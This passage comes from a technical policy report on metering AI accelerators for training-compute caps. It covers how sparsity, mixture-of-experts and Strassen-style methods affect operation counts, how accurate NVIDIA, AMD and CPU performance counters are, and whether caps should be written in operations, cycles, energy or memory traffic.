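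A meter beside the multipliers would count only the multiplications the chip executes. A nominal count, which includes skipped multiplications, would require the meter to sit ahead of the circuit that removes zeros and read the full matrix dimensions. Even then, it would miss any zeros that software had already removed. The executed count is easier to build, but it gives developers a reason to design networks full of zeros, which could weaken a cap considerably if chips that skip zeros became common in training.

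### What does Rubin's headline figure count?

NVIDIA's specifications for Rubin, its newest accelerator, list 50 quadrillion operations per second for "NVFP4 Inference" and 35 quadrillion for "NVFP4 Training". Footnotes label the inference figure sparse and the training figure dense, so the advertised gain from sparsity is a factor of about 1.43 instead of two.

Accounts differ on how Rubin reaches the higher figure. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes an "adaptive compression" engine that removes zeros from the data as they pass through, without turning any other value into zero. The speedup would then depend on how many zeros the data contained. NVIDIA's later talk at the Hot Chips conference described something closer to the older scheme. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026),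 Rubin uses a 2:4 format, skips values that are merely close to zero, and does so only if the user sets a flag in the inference software. The talk is probably the better guide because it is more recent and comes from the manufacturer.

In an article on Rubin's architecture, NVIDIA describes one use, in a language model's attention step. This step compares every token with every other token to get a table of scores, then uses the scores to combine information from the tokens. Both parts are matrix multiplications, and each nominally takes 2n²d operations for n tokens and vectors of length d. According to NVIDIA, the chip computes the scores in full, packs them into 2:4 form and runs the second multiplication sparsely. It would then execute 2n²d operations for the first multiplication and n²d for the second, or 75% of the nominal total.

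Whether the cap counts nominal or executed operations would make a large difference to a capped Rubin. If the headline figure assumes 2:4 skipping throughout, a chip running at 50 quadrillion nominal operations per second executes only 25 quadrillion. The table shows how long the chip would take to reach a cap of 10²² operations at these peak rates.

| Mode and count | Operations added per second | Time to reach the cap |
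|---|---|---|
| Dense, either count | 35 quadrillion | 3.3 days |
| Sparse, nominal count | 50 quadrillion | 2.3 days |
| Sparse, executed count | 25 quadrillion | 4.6 days |

If the counter counts only executed multiplications, switching on sparsity would make the chip faster and its allowance last longer. For now this mainly concerns inference. The Hot Chips talk also mentioned structured sparsity for training, but NVIDIA quotes only dense rates for training. Chu and colleagues add that many engineers doubt the sparse mode will work well, and that programmers largely ignored NVIDIA's earlier sparse modes.

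### Experts that sit idle

Mixture-of-experts models save far more arithmetic, and developers already train them at full scale. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*, leading models have moved to this design. Pedersen and colleagues followed the training of one such model on 6,144 GPUs, and Nemotron 3 Ultra is another.

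Nemotron 3 Ultra uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token, and its training run was below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A dense model of the same total size would have needed ten times as many operations to train on the same text, about 6.6 × 10²⁵, which is well above the threshold.

A nominal count that included a mixture-of-experts model's idle experts would be nearly impossible to enforce on a chip. With 2:4 sparsity, the chip receives a special instruction that reveals the skipping, but when a token bypasses an expert, the chip receives no instruction for the skipped work, and the expert's weights may be on a different GPU. To count that work, a meter would need a trustworthy description of the whole model and of how the developer had spread it across the cluster. Counting idle experts would also be hard to justify, since they do no computing for that token.

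A cap therefore has to count executed work, which would give developers another reason to build models with more experts and activate fewer of them, as they already do to save money. A limit based on experience with dense models would allow more capability than its designers intended.

Calculating the active work from a model's design is also error-prone. Pedersen and colleagues investigated a 288-GPU job whose software reported 54% utilization while the hardware counters showed 26%. The model shrank its internal vectors from 2,048 numbers to 512 before passing them to the experts, but the software's formula used 2,048 for the experts' work, which inflated the operation count about threefold. The corrected formula gave 18%. The counters still read higher, probably in part because they include padding and other work that the formula omits. In a second case, the formula treated every layer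 of a mixed design as an ordinary dense layer. A cap based on developers' own formulas would be subject to mistakes like these, and an overcount like the one in the 288-GPU job would put the developer at a disadvantage.

### Seven multiplications instead of eight

A program can also reduce the count without any zeros or idle weights. Multiplying two 2 by 2 matrices normally takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. For a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and another with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the seven products are:

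1. (1 + 4) × (5 + 8) = 65
2. (3 + 4) × 5 = 35
3. 1 × (6 − 8) = −2
4. 4 × (7 − 5) = 8
5. (1 + 2) × 8 = 24
6. (3 − 1) × (5 + 6) = 22
7. (2 − 4) × (7 + 8) = −30

The top-left entry of the answer is 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19, the same as 1 × 5 + 2 × 7. The other three entries (22, 43 and 50) also come from adding and subtracting these products.

Strassen's method is pointless for single numbers because it needs 18 additions and subtractions. But each "number" can be a large block of a matrix, and adding blocks takes far fewer operations than multiplying them. For two 4,096-wide matrices, the method multiplies seven pairs of 2,048-wide blocks instead of eight, which takes 1.20 × 10¹¹ operations instead of 1.37 × 10¹¹. The block additions add about 75 million. Applying the method again inside each block requires 49 multiplications instead of 64, a saving of 23%. Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaTensor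 found further schemes, including one that multiplies a 3 by 4 grid of blocks by a 4 by 5 grid with 47 multiplications instead of 60.

In *FalconGEMM*, Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2026) built software that picks the best scheme for each multiplication. On NVIDIA's H20 it beat the fastest standard library by about 7.5% in BF16. They calculate speed as 2MNK divided by the time taken, so some of their results exceed the chip's theoretical peak, which would be impossible if they counted only executed operations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied one level of Strassen with 8-bit integers, and the layers that used it took about 89% of their usual time, close to the ideal of 87.5%.

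These methods have drawbacks that may explain why the published gains for whole models come from inference. Adding two blocks before multiplying them can double the size of the numbers, so *Beyond Accuracy* restricts its 8-bit integers to values up to 63, which loses one bit of precision. FP4 has hardly any precision to spare. The chip also has to move the extra blocks to and from memory. By Zhu and colleagues' formula, one level of Strassen saves time on an A100 in FP32 once square matrices are about 1,300 wide. With NVIDIA's figures for Rubin in FP16, the threshold is nearly 11,000. The difference arises mostly because FP16 arithmetic runs on the tensor cores, which are so much faster than the ordinary cores used for FP32 that moving the extra blocks takes a larger share of the time.

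Under a cap, a developer who is short of allowance rather than time might accept a slower program that uses 23% fewer operations. The chip cannot detect this because its tensor cores receive ordinary matrix multiplications, so the only workable count is of operations executed. The saving is modest and fairly predictable, so a regulator worried about two levels of Strassen could set the limit about a quarter lower, but developers who used the standard method would lose that much of their allowance too.

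## How accurately do today's chips count their own work?

Engineers built the performance counters in today's accelerators for tuning software, so nobody has needed them to be permanent or hard to manipulate. In May 2026, NVIDIA engineers published a large test of the counters' accuracy. The results give a fair idea of how well a meter built on similar circuits could work.

### What the counters record

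NVIDIA's GPUs offer two kinds of reading, the more detailed of which counts operations by number format. A reply in *Tensor Core Flops*, a thread on the company's developer forum, lists these counters for the RTX 3090's chip. The chip has separate counters for BF16, FP16, FP64, several integer formats and TF32 (a shortened version of FP32 that tensor cores accept). For most formats, it also counts sparse and dense instructions separately. These are most of the distinctions a cap would need.

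Programmers read the counts with a profiling tool that is unsuited to continuous use. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide*, a GPU can collect only a limited number of hardware counters at once. If a programmer asks for more, the tool saves the GPU's memory, runs a piece of the program, restores the memory and runs the same piece again to collect the next group. Another mode reruns the whole application, which would be impractical for a three-month training run. But a cap would need only a few counters, so a chipmaker could give each one its own register.

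The second kind of reading is the tensor-active share, the fraction of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are executing instructions. Data centers read it continuously through DCGM, NVIDIA's monitoring software. NVIDIA's *Profiling* describes it as an average over an interval, which is one second by default and can't be shorter than 100 milliseconds. A reading of 20% could mean that a fifth of the chip was busy all the time or that the whole chip was busy a fifth of the time. The difference matters to a programmer looking for a bottleneck, but it doesn't affect a total.

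A percentage is awkward to turn into a total, though, because software has to convert every reading back into an amount of work and add up the results. The hardware may already have counters better suited to this. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a related NVIDIA interface that uses continuously integrated counters, so it doesn't miss short bursts of activity. Users give it a start and an end point and get a metric for the time between, but they cannot retrieve the raw counter values.

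AMD documents a similar pair of measurements. Its *Pipeline metrics* lists matrix operations by format and the percentage of time the matrix unit is busy. AMD groups the operations only by input format, whereas NVIDIA's counters also separate FP16 work with an FP16 running sum from FP16 work with an FP32 one. AMD counts 4-bit and 6-bit operations together, which would be a problem only if a cap weighted the two differently. *MI200 Performance Counters and Metrics*, which covers an older series of AMD accelerators, gives the matrix counts in units of 512 operations. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices would add about 268 million to such a counter.

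AMD also warns that its operation totals ignore whether an instruction's lanes, the parallel slots that each handle one piece of data, are switched on. An instruction with every lane off adds as much as one with every lane working. This can only raise the count, so it would use up some of the user's allowance but wouldn't help anyone get around a cap. A bigger obstacle is that some of AMD's accelerators have no operation counters, according to AMD's *System Speed-of-Light*. Profiling also changes how programs run, because the tool makes kernels (the small programs a GPU executes) run one after another even if they would normally overlap, according to AMD's *Profile mode*.

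Google's *Unlocking TPU performance* (2026) describes a profiler that marks when each stretch of machine code runs and shows how busy the matrix unit is. Software calculates the utilization figures from the code itself, a method called static analysis. This works because each TPU instruction bundle specifies what every unit does in a given cycle. The profiler is useful for tuning, but a compute cap could rely on its figures only if the analysis software were trusted.

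### From busy cycles to operations

In a sample run in NVIDIA's documentation, a test program runs an A100 at about 253 trillion FP16 operations per second while the tensor-active share reads 93%. The A100's rated peak is 312 trillion, so the chip was running at 81% of peak. A clock running at about 87% of its maximum speed would account for the difference. GPUs constantly adjust their clocks to control heat and power, and the tensor-active share doesn't reflect this because it is the fraction of elapsed clock cycles in which the tensor cores were active.

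Pedersen and colleagues, the NVIDIA engineers, therefore multiply the two ratios:

utilization ≈ tensor-active share × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

In one test, an H100 multiplying 16,384-wide BF16 matrices ran at an average clock of 1,352 MHz, 0.74 times the tensor cores' maximum of 1,830 MHz. If the tensor cores were active in 90% of cycles, utilization would be about 66%, which corresponds to 658 trillion operations per second.

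The clock can also cause error, because the monitoring software reads its speed at a single instant and the speed varies. In that test, it moved between about 1,201 and 1,558 MHz. The effect was very small in 50-minute tests on a GB200, where reading the clock only every 30 seconds shifted a utilization of about 55% by less than 0.22 percentage points in 95% of cases.

Using the wrong maximum clock speed would cause a larger error. The H100's general clock can reach 1,980 MHz, and dividing by that instead of the tensor-core maximum of 1,830 MHz would underestimate the work by about 8%. NVIDIA has not published a separate tensor-core clock for the GB200, so Pedersen and colleagues used the general one, which reproduces the chip's advertised peak.

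A cap could avoid both errors by counting active cycles directly. An H100 does 540,672 FP16 operations in a fully active cycle at any clock speed, so a cap based on a running total of active cycles doesn't need to measure clock speed.

### How much padding adds

The counters include padding, the extra arithmetic a GPU does because it computes every tile of the output in full. To measure it, Pedersen and colleagues profiled multiplications of square matrices from 128 to 16,384 wide, in steps of 128, and about 1,000 more with random widths. They compared the hardware's operation count for each with 2MNK, the count without padding.

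For matrix widths of at least 4,096 that were multiples of 128, the extra work averaged 2% to 3% and never exceeded about 9%. For random widths in the same range, it averaged around 5%, with a maximum of about 12%. It could exceed 50% for matrices narrower than 512, but training a large model rarely involves matrices that small.

The extra work can come from rounding up twice. Suppose the library computes a 4,096 by 4,096 output in tiles of 256 by 160. Sixteen tiles fit exactly in one direction. In the other, 25.6 tiles would cover the output, so the GPU computes 26, which adds 1.6% to the work. Recent GPUs also group tiles into clusters and round up to a whole number of clusters. If clusters are two tiles high, an output 4,352 rows high needs 17 rows of tiles, but the GPU computes 18, which adds another 5.9%.

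These results are also the best evidence that the detailed counters are accurate. NVIDIA's newer kernels include the tile and cluster sizes in their names, so Pedersen and colleagues could calculate exactly how many operations each kernel should execute. The hardware count matched the calculation to within 1,000 operations in every case they tested. For a 4,096-wide multiplication, an error of 1,000 would be less than one part in 100 million.

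They could not do the same calculation for older kernels, whose names don't include all the sizes. The library often used these kernels for TF32, and padding then reached as much as 33% for small matrices. The library also sometimes ran TF32 jobs largely on the FP16 hardware. A count by format therefore shows which circuits did the work, and these may not match the format the programmer requested.

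### 3,500 controlled multiplications

The tensor-active share is a cruder measure, so Pedersen and colleagues tested it separately. They ran 500 matrix multiplications of random sizes in each of seven combinations of chip and format. They repeated each one for five minutes while the software sampled the counters 10,000 times a second. They calculated true utilization from the operation count (2MNK), the time taken and the chip's peak rate, and compared it with the counter-based estimate before and after correcting the estimate for padding, which they measured in a separate profiling run.

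| Chip and format | Average error before correction (percentage points) | Average error after correction | Within 2 points before correction | Within 2 points after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.90 | 0.06 | 64% | 100% |
| H100, TF32 | 3.46 | 0.50 | 44% | 99% |
| H100, FP8 | 1.58 | 0.07 | 73% | 100% |
| GB200, FP16 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 86% | 100% |
| GB200, TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 | 65% | 100% |
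| GB200, FP8 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 96% | 100% |
| GB200, NVFP4 | 1.21 | 1.15 | 87% | 95% |

On the H100, padding explains nearly all of the error in FP16 and FP8. On the GB200, correcting for padding halves the average error in TF32 but barely changes it in the other formats, slightly increasing it in FP8. The corrected estimates there are about one point too low, probably because of the frequent sampling, Pedersen and colleagues think.

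A data center would normally have only the uncorrected figures, because the correction requires profiling each multiplication separately. This matters less for a cap on executed operations, which should include padding because the chip executes it. The corrected column is therefore the better guide to how closely active cycles follow executed operations, and the uncorrected column shows how far the total would differ from a developer's own calculation.

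The errors are in percentage points of utilization, which makes them look smaller than they are relative to the operations performed. An error of two points is 4% of the operations if a chip runs at 50% utilization, but 8% if it runs at 25%, which was about the average utilization across the 608 real training jobs in the next test.

### 608 real training jobs

Those jobs ran on H100s in a commercial cluster over two weeks in August and September 2025. Each used 8 to 5,888 GPUs, and they came from 26 users in one research group. The training software, Megatron-LM, calculated utilization from a formula for the model's operations, and Pedersen and colleagues compared its figures with the counters' readings.

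Average utilization was almost identical, at 25.1% from the software and 25.0% from the counters, but the two figures agreed much less well for individual jobs. They differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the average utilization, and their correlation (r) was only 0.53. The correlation rose to 0.78 after Pedersen and colleagues removed 82 jobs whose software used a faulty formula.

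Correlation is a weak test of a meter because it only measures whether two figures rise and fall together. A counter that always recorded half the true work would have a perfect correlation of 1. The size of the gap between the two figures is more informative, and it varied a lot between groups of jobs. The table shows some of the groups, including those with faulty formulas, and adds the gap as a share of the software's figure.

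| GPUs per job | Jobs | Average utilization from software | Average gap (percentage points) | Gap as a share of utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 | 23.8% | 12.2 | 51% |
| 64 | 52 | 23.6% | 2.2 | 9% |
| 288 | 65 | 40.1% | 18.0 | 45% |
| 512 | 144 | 23.9% | 3.6 | 15% |
| 768 | 57 | 16.9% | 1.2 | 7% |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0% | 4.1 | 12% |
| 1,536 | 10 | 12.4% | 0.3 | 2% |
| 2,944 | 33 | 24.0% | 2.6 | 11% |
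| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6% | 1.5 | 11% |

For jobs with at least 768 GPUs, the ones a training cap would mostly apply to, the gap was 2% to 12% of the software's count. That seems small enough for a limit that policymakers would probably set to the nearest power of ten, or perhaps the nearest half power.

Where the two figures disagreed, it is harder to tell which was wrong. The 288-GPU group includes the job with the inflated formula for its experts. Correcting that formula lowered the software's figure from 54.27% to 18.45%, but the counters' reading of 25.58% was still 39% higher. Padding of the usual size would explain only a small part of that gap.

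With the other faulty formula, for the mixed design, the software reported 24.51% utilization while the counters showed 15.56%. After the developers fixed the formula, the software reported 17.8% to 18.0% in later runs of a similar model on 1,536 GPUs, and the counters showed 18.5% to 18.7%.

Pedersen and colleagues conclude that large disagreements consistently came from the software's formulas. This is true of the cases they investigated, but even without the 82 faulty jobs, about one job in six still had a gap of more than 10 points. Some of the formulas for these remaining jobs may have had other mistakes, or the counter readings may have been wrong. There is no way to tell from the study, because it has only two imperfect counts for real training jobs and no exact one.

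Most jobs also don't have software figures, which is a more basic weakness. When the engineers reviewed a collection of NVIDIA's own clusters, only about 20% of the workloads reported their utilization. The counters covered all of them, without any changes to the training code.

### Arithmetic done twice

One of the larger disagreements between the software and the counters came from activation recomputation, a common way to save memory, rather than from a mistaken layer size. For an 8-billion-parameter model that generates images and videos, trained on 256 GB200s, the software showed 26% utilization and the counters showed 34%.

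Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights. The backward pass needs the intermediate values (activations) from the forward pass. Storing them all can take more memory than a GPU has, so developers often discard most of them and recalculate them during the backward pass.

If the forward pass takes F operations, the backward pass takes about 2F, for a total of about 3F. With full recomputation, the chip repeats the forward pass, which raises the total to about 4F. The developer's formula left out the extra F. Including it raised the software's figure to 33%, within one percentage point of the counters' figure.

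Under a cap on executed operations, training the same model with full recomputation would therefore use a third more of a developer's allowance. A run that nominally takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations would use 4 × 10²⁴. The extra arithmetic doesn't improve the model, so developers would have a reason to avoid it by buying GPUs with more memory or spreading the model over more GPUs. A regulator would also have to account for recomputation when comparing chip totals with a legal threshold, because a developer could report 3F and a meter could record 4F for the same run, and both figures could be correct.

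### One reading, up to four different totals

The tensor-active share does not account for the number format, so converting it to an operation count requires knowing which formats a job used. At full clock speed, a GB200 with a reading of 25% performs about 625 trillion operations per second in BF16 but 2,500 trillion in NVFP4.

Most 4-bit training mixes formats, so converting a percentage reading into operations per second requires an average peak rate. Pedersen and colleagues divide the total number of operations by the time they would take if each format ran at its own peak. Suppose half of a job's operations are in BF16, with a peak of 2,500 trillion per second, and half are in NVFP4, with a peak of 10,000 trillion. The average is 1 ÷ (0.5/2,500 + 0.5/10,000) = 4,000 trillion operations per second. The slower format has more influence because the chip spends more time on it. For this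 job, a reading of 25% means 1,000 trillion operations per second.

The method works well when the mix of formats is known. On the 6,144-GPU training run, the counters and the software agreed to within one point on average, both in mixed formats and in BF16 alone. The correlation was 0.72 for individual readings and 0.98 for averages over each of the run's 174 jobs. This is encouraging for a cap because random errors in short readings largely cancel out in a long total, though systematic errors, such as those from assuming the wrong format, do not.

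The conversion may also become less accurate in shorter formats. In tests on large matrices, the speedups over TF32 calculated from the counters were 1.85 times for BF16, 3.51 for FP8 and 6.75 for NVFP4. The measured speedups were 1.78, 3.27 and 6.10, so the counter-based figures were 4%, 7% and 11% too high. Handling the scale factors may keep the tensor cores busy without adding useful operations, though the paper doesn't test this.

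An error of 11% is tolerable, but if a meter recorded only active cycles, a developer could hide three quarters of the operations by claiming to train in BF16 while using NVFP4. The format-specific tallies avoid this problem, so they are a better basis for a cap written in operations. A cap written in active cycles would not require converting cycles to operations.

### Work outside the tensor cores

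Pedersen and colleagues don't count operations on the GPU's ordinary cores, which handle everything except matrix multiplication. They consider the omission negligible because matrix multiplication makes up 99.8% of the operations in a standard transformer layer. They are right for normal training, and the omission is much smaller than the padding.

A developer could avoid a cap by moving the matrix multiplication to the ordinary cores, where it would not be counted. On an H100, these cores do a sixteenth as many operations per cycle as the tensor cores. With all 132 processor blocks running at 1,980 MHz, they do about 67 trillion operations per second, or 2.1 × 10²¹ in a year. At peak rates, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 4,700 H100s a year on the ordinary cores, compared with 320 on the tensor cores.

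Few developers would want to pay for 15 times as many chips, so the slowness of the ordinary cores is a fairly strong deterrent. It would be a weaker deterrent for a government or company that already had a large stock of capped chips with no allowance left, because a cap that only turned off the tensor cores would leave those chips with about 7% of their former speed.

Chipmakers could close this gap, because the ordinary cores have counters too. NVIDIA's monitoring software reports separate activity figures for FP64, FP32 and FP16 arithmetic outside the tensor cores. The FP32 figure also includes integer instructions, such as those that compute memory addresses, so it would overstate the floating-point work. AMD's profiler adds the operations of its ordinary and matrix units into a single total, so what a count includes is mostly a design choice.

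### The older record from CPUs

Researchers have tested the counters in ordinary processors (CPUs) for much longer, and the results are a reason for caution. In *Non-Determinism and Overcount on Modern Hardware Performance Counter Implementations* (2013), Weaver, Terpstra and Moore wrote by hand a test program that executes about 227 million instructions, so they knew exactly what each processor should count. They ran it ten times on each of eleven Intel and AMD processors.

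Counts often changed from run to run even when the program did exactly the same thing, mainly because most counters went up by one at every hardware interrupt, such as one from a timer. This had little effect on total instruction counts. Other errors were consistent across runs. One Intel processor, for example, counted every 64-bit multiplication twice.

Counts of arithmetic were much worse. For the same program, the multiplication counter recorded about 600,000 on one Intel processor and 70 million on an AMD one. On an Intel Nehalem, one run differed from the average by 11%. Counts from counters labeled floating-point also differed several-fold, because some counted only arithmetic and others counted any instruction that involved floating-point numbers. Some counted the program's instructions, and others counted the smaller steps into which the processor divided them. On some AMD processors,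 however, the floating-point count was the same in all ten runs.

A counter can also be accurate for one kind of instruction and useless for another. In *Validation of hardware events for successful performance pattern identification*, Röhl, Eitzinger and colleagues (2017) tested Intel's Haswell processor and found its floating-point counter accurate to within 0.16% for AVX instructions, which process several numbers at once. The counter stayed at zero for programs that used older or one-at-a-time instructions. It read too high when a program loaded its data in two halves, because it counted part of the loading as arithmetic.

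*CounterPoint* (Lindsay, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) suggests that poor documentation is still a problem. It also notes that modern processors offer thousands of countable events but usually have only four to eight physical counters, so software has to switch the counters between events and estimate what it missed. In the paper's tests on Haswell, the noise from measuring 19 events at once hid a contradiction the researchers were looking for.

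They also found readings that seemed impossible. Experts believed that a Haswell processor checks a small cache exactly once each time it looks up where data is in memory, so there could not be more cache misses than lookups. The counters recorded more misses than lookups. The most likely explanation is that Haswell merges or abandons some lookups in ways Intel never documented, which means the counters were probably right and experts had misunderstood the chip.

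Most of these problems have more to do with chipmakers' freedom to define events as they like than with the difficulty of counting. According to Röhl and colleagues, none of the main vendors of these processors guarantees accurate counts. A cap would need such a guarantee, along with a public definition of what the meter counts and a test program like Weaver and colleagues' to check it. GPUs make this easier in one respect, since a few kinds of matrix instruction account for nearly all the work. But the detailed GPU evidence comes from NVIDIA engineers testing NVIDIA's chips, so independent tests on this scale would be useful.

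### What if the owner wants a low count?

Everyone in the NVIDIA study wanted accurate readings, but under a cap the chip's owner would benefit from readings that were too low. Today's counters offer very little protection against that. Collecting DCGM's profiling metrics requires administrator rights, which the owner of a data center has. An administrator can also pause the collection with one command, after which the software returns blanks until someone resumes it. NVIDIA provides this command because its other profiling tools need the same hardware, but under a cap an owner could use it to stop the monitoring.

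Unusual configurations can produce strange figures even when nobody is cheating. In another forum thread, *DCGM_FI_PROF_SM_ACTIVE is showing a value higher than 100% for MIG devices*, a user who had divided a GPU into two partitions reported a reading of 129% active time for one of them. This metric is different from the tensor-active share, and the fault may well lie in the software that calculates the percentage. Still, because owners would look for configurations in which a cap's meter failed, the meter would have to work correctly in every configuration the chip allows.

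Some security researchers have tried to use performance counters to defend programs against an attacker who controls the operating system. In *HPCCFA*, Pott, Wilke and colleagues (2026) predict how many instructions and branches a program should execute between two points and stop it if the counters show different numbers. Their prototype, built on an unmodified small commercial processor, reliably detected tampering in short, simple stretches of code but often missed it in long ones.

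Their design depends on two conditions that a compute cap would also need. The counters must give the same result every time, and a trusted layer of software below the operating system must control them so that neither the operating system nor the protected program can reach them. They also assume that the counters have no bugs and that nobody attacks the hardware physically. Designers of a compute cap could not rule out physical attacks, because whoever gains most from a low count would have the chip in their own building. They might therefore want a second meter to check the first.

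## Which quantity should a cap be written in?

A chip could keep totals other than an operation count. In their 2024 report, Kulp and colleagues at RAND also suggested running time, energy and memory traffic. In a passage that O'Gara and colleagues quote, the report leaves the list open to anything else that helps tell workloads apart. O'Gara and colleagues also adapt a longer table from the report, which adds clock cycles, integer arithmetic and traffic between chips.

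Some of these quantities are more useful for identifying a job than for limiting it. Heavy traffic between chips, for example, suggests that many chips are working on one model. A cap needs a quantity that the chip can measure. A unit of that quantity should also mean the same on different chips, and the total should track the arithmetic that goes into training.

The table shows how seven candidates do on these tests. For the second test, it compares readings for the same 4,096-wide matrix multiplication on an H100 in FP16 and a GB200 in NVFP4. The figures assume peak rates, 16-bit output, no repeated memory transfers, and rated power of 700 watts for the H100 and 1,200 watts for the GB200.

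| Quantity | Can the chip measure it? | H100 in FP16 | GB200 in NVFP4 | Does it track training arithmetic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered-on time | Yes, with a steady clock | 139 µs | 14 µs | Weakly, since idle time counts |
| Clock cycles | Yes | 254,200 | 28,340 | Weakly, since idle cycles count |
| Tensor-active cycles | Yes, on NVIDIA and AMD chips | 254,200 | 28,340 | Well, within one chip model and format |
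| Executed multiply-accumulates | Yes, on most chips | 69 billion | 69 billion | Best of the seven |
| Bit-weighted operations | Yes, with a tally for each format | 2.2 trillion | 0.55 trillion | Well, within one format |
| Energy | Roughly | 0.10 joules | 0.02 joules | Loosely |
| Bytes moved to and from memory | Yes | 101 MB | 52 MB | Poorly |

Only the count of multiply-accumulates is the same in both cases, though padding would change it by a few percent. The bit-weighted total differs because of the number format, and would be the same on both chips if both used FP16. Time, cycles and energy differ because of both the format and the chip.

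### The case for clock cycles

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed licenses that each let one chip run for a set number of clock cycles. His sample license allows 10¹⁵. He chose cycles partly because every AI chip can count them. Chips probably also contain several clocks, so a design could compare them to detect tampering. He also chose cycles because they are the closest proxy for the time a chip is in use, which he considers a simple basis for regulation, and because he wanted to switch chips on or off rather than control their use in detail.

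These are good reasons if the aim is to make smuggled or stolen chips useless. Such a chip stops when its license runs out, and it hardly matters how much arithmetic it did in its last week. O'Gara and colleagues go further than the claim about time and credit Petrie with the view that cycles are an effective proxy for the number of operations used in training. The sample license shows why that view is doubtful.

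Even as a measure of time, a cycle count can be off by almost half, because clock speeds vary. On an H100, 10¹⁵ cycles last 5.8 days at the general clock's maximum of 1,980 MHz and 6.3 days at the tensor cores' maximum of 1,830 MHz, so a license would have to specify which clock's cycles it limits. At 1,352 MHz, the average in the H100 test by NVIDIA's engineers, the same number of cycles would last 8.6 days.

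The number of operations varies much more. An H100 can do anywhere from zero to 540,672 FP16 operations in a cycle, or up to twice as many in FP8.

| How the chip uses its 10¹⁵ cycles | Operations |
|---|---|
| H100, idle | 0 |
| H100, FP16 at 25% utilization | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| H100, FP16 at peak | 5.4 × 10²⁰ |
| H100, FP8 at peak | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| GB200, FP16 at peak | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| GB200, NVFP4 at peak | 4.8 × 10²¹ |

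Suppose an issuer wants to permit a training run of 10²⁵ operations on H100s and assumes FP16 at 25% utilization, about the average in the study of 608 training jobs. The run needs about 74,000 licenses. With 5,000 chips, each chip uses about 15 licenses over three months. But a developer who somehow reached the peak rate in FP8 could use the same licenses for 8 × 10²⁵ operations. The issuer could prevent this by assuming the peak FP8 rate and granting only an eighth as many licenses, but a developer running FP16 at 25% utilization would then run out after an eighth of the intended training.

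No real training job reaches the peak, so the full factor of eight is unlikely. But in the same study, average utilization ranged from 12% to 40% across the groups of jobs listed earlier, a factor of three even without a change of number format. Chips of different generations would also need different licenses.

One advantage of counting cycles is that it sets a firm upper limit on the number of operations. An H100 at full tensor-core throughput can do at most about 1.1 × 10²¹ FP8 operations in 10¹⁵ cycles, whatever software it runs, so an operation counter that showed a higher figure would be faulty.

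A count of tensor-active cycles leaves out idle time, but the work done in each cycle still depends on the chip and the number format. An issuer could correct for the chip with a fixed multiplier for each chip model, but not for the format.

### Energy and memory traffic

Energy is the easiest of the candidate quantities for an inspector to measure from outside the chip. A sealed meter on a server's power cable would work even if the owner had tampered with the accelerator, although it would also record the energy used by fans and other components. If a chip had drawn 700 watts for a week and its operation counter had barely increased, an inspector would have reason to look more closely.

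On-chip measurements are less dependable. On the A100 and H100, NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool samples power for only a quarter of the running time, so it can miss large changes in the rest. *Wattchmen* (Tran, Maiterth and colleagues, 2026) calls current techniques for attributing a GPU's energy use to particular programs inaccurate, inflexible or outdated. Such attribution is harder than measuring the chip's total energy use. A rule that treated training differently from other work would need it, but a cap on total energy would not.

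Even with better measurements, the amount of computation done per joule would vary between chips. At their rated power and peak speed, an H100 does about 1.4 trillion FP16 operations per joule and a GB200 does about 2.1 trillion, or 8.3 trillion in NVFP4. An energy cap would therefore become looser with each new generation unless regulators kept lowering it. Owners could also do more operations under the same cap by running chips more slowly, since a lower clock speed usually allows a lower voltage, which reduces the energy each operation takes.

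A cap on clock cycles would create a similar incentive in some programs. While the tensor cores wait for data from memory, a slower clock goes through fewer cycles. The developer would lose some speed but could do more arithmetic under each license. Neither method would increase the amount of arithmetic allowed under a cap on operations.

Memory traffic is the worst of the candidates for limiting training. In the 4,096-wide FP16 multiplication, the chip does about 1,400 operations for every byte it moves, because it uses each number thousands of times. When a model generates text for a single user, the chip must read nearly all the active weights for each token. Each 16-bit weight takes two bytes and contributes one multiply-accumulate, which counts as two operations, so the chip does about one operation per byte.

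Companies perform more operations per byte moved by serving many users at once, but generating text still tends to move much more data per operation than training does. A byte cap strict enough to limit training would therefore restrict ordinary chatbots first. A byte count might be more useful as a clue to what a chip is doing, which is how O'Gara and colleagues use it in their table. They also suggest that tracking several quantities would make tampering harder and give regulators other measures to use if the key inputs to AI development changed.

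### Should shorter numbers count for less?

That leaves multiply-accumulates, either counted equally or weighted by bit length. Weighting has some appeal because it roughly matches the work the hardware does. On chips like the H100, where counting busy cycles in effect counts bits, a tensor-active cycle counter could easily check the weighted total.

A cap on training should track what the arithmetic achieves, but bit weighting counts an NVFP4 operation as a quarter of a BF16 one, even though training tests with large models suggest it contributes nearly as much. A limit of 10²⁵ operations at 16 bits becomes 1.6 × 10²⁶ when each operation is multiplied by its bit length. A run entirely in 4-bit numbers could fit 4 × 10²⁵ operations under that limit. Developers usually keep about 15% of the layers in BF16. If those layers account for 15% of the operations, the average length is 5.8 bits and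 the limit allows about 2.8 times as many operations as it would at 16 bits, so developers could train a larger model under the same cap and keep most of the benefit.

Bit weighting also fits some chips badly. The GB300 does FP4 arithmetic three times as fast as FP8, so an hour of FP4 at peak would use 1.5 times as much of a bit-weighted allowance as an hour of FP8 at peak. On Rubin, an hour of FP8 at peak would use more than twice as much as an hour of FP16.

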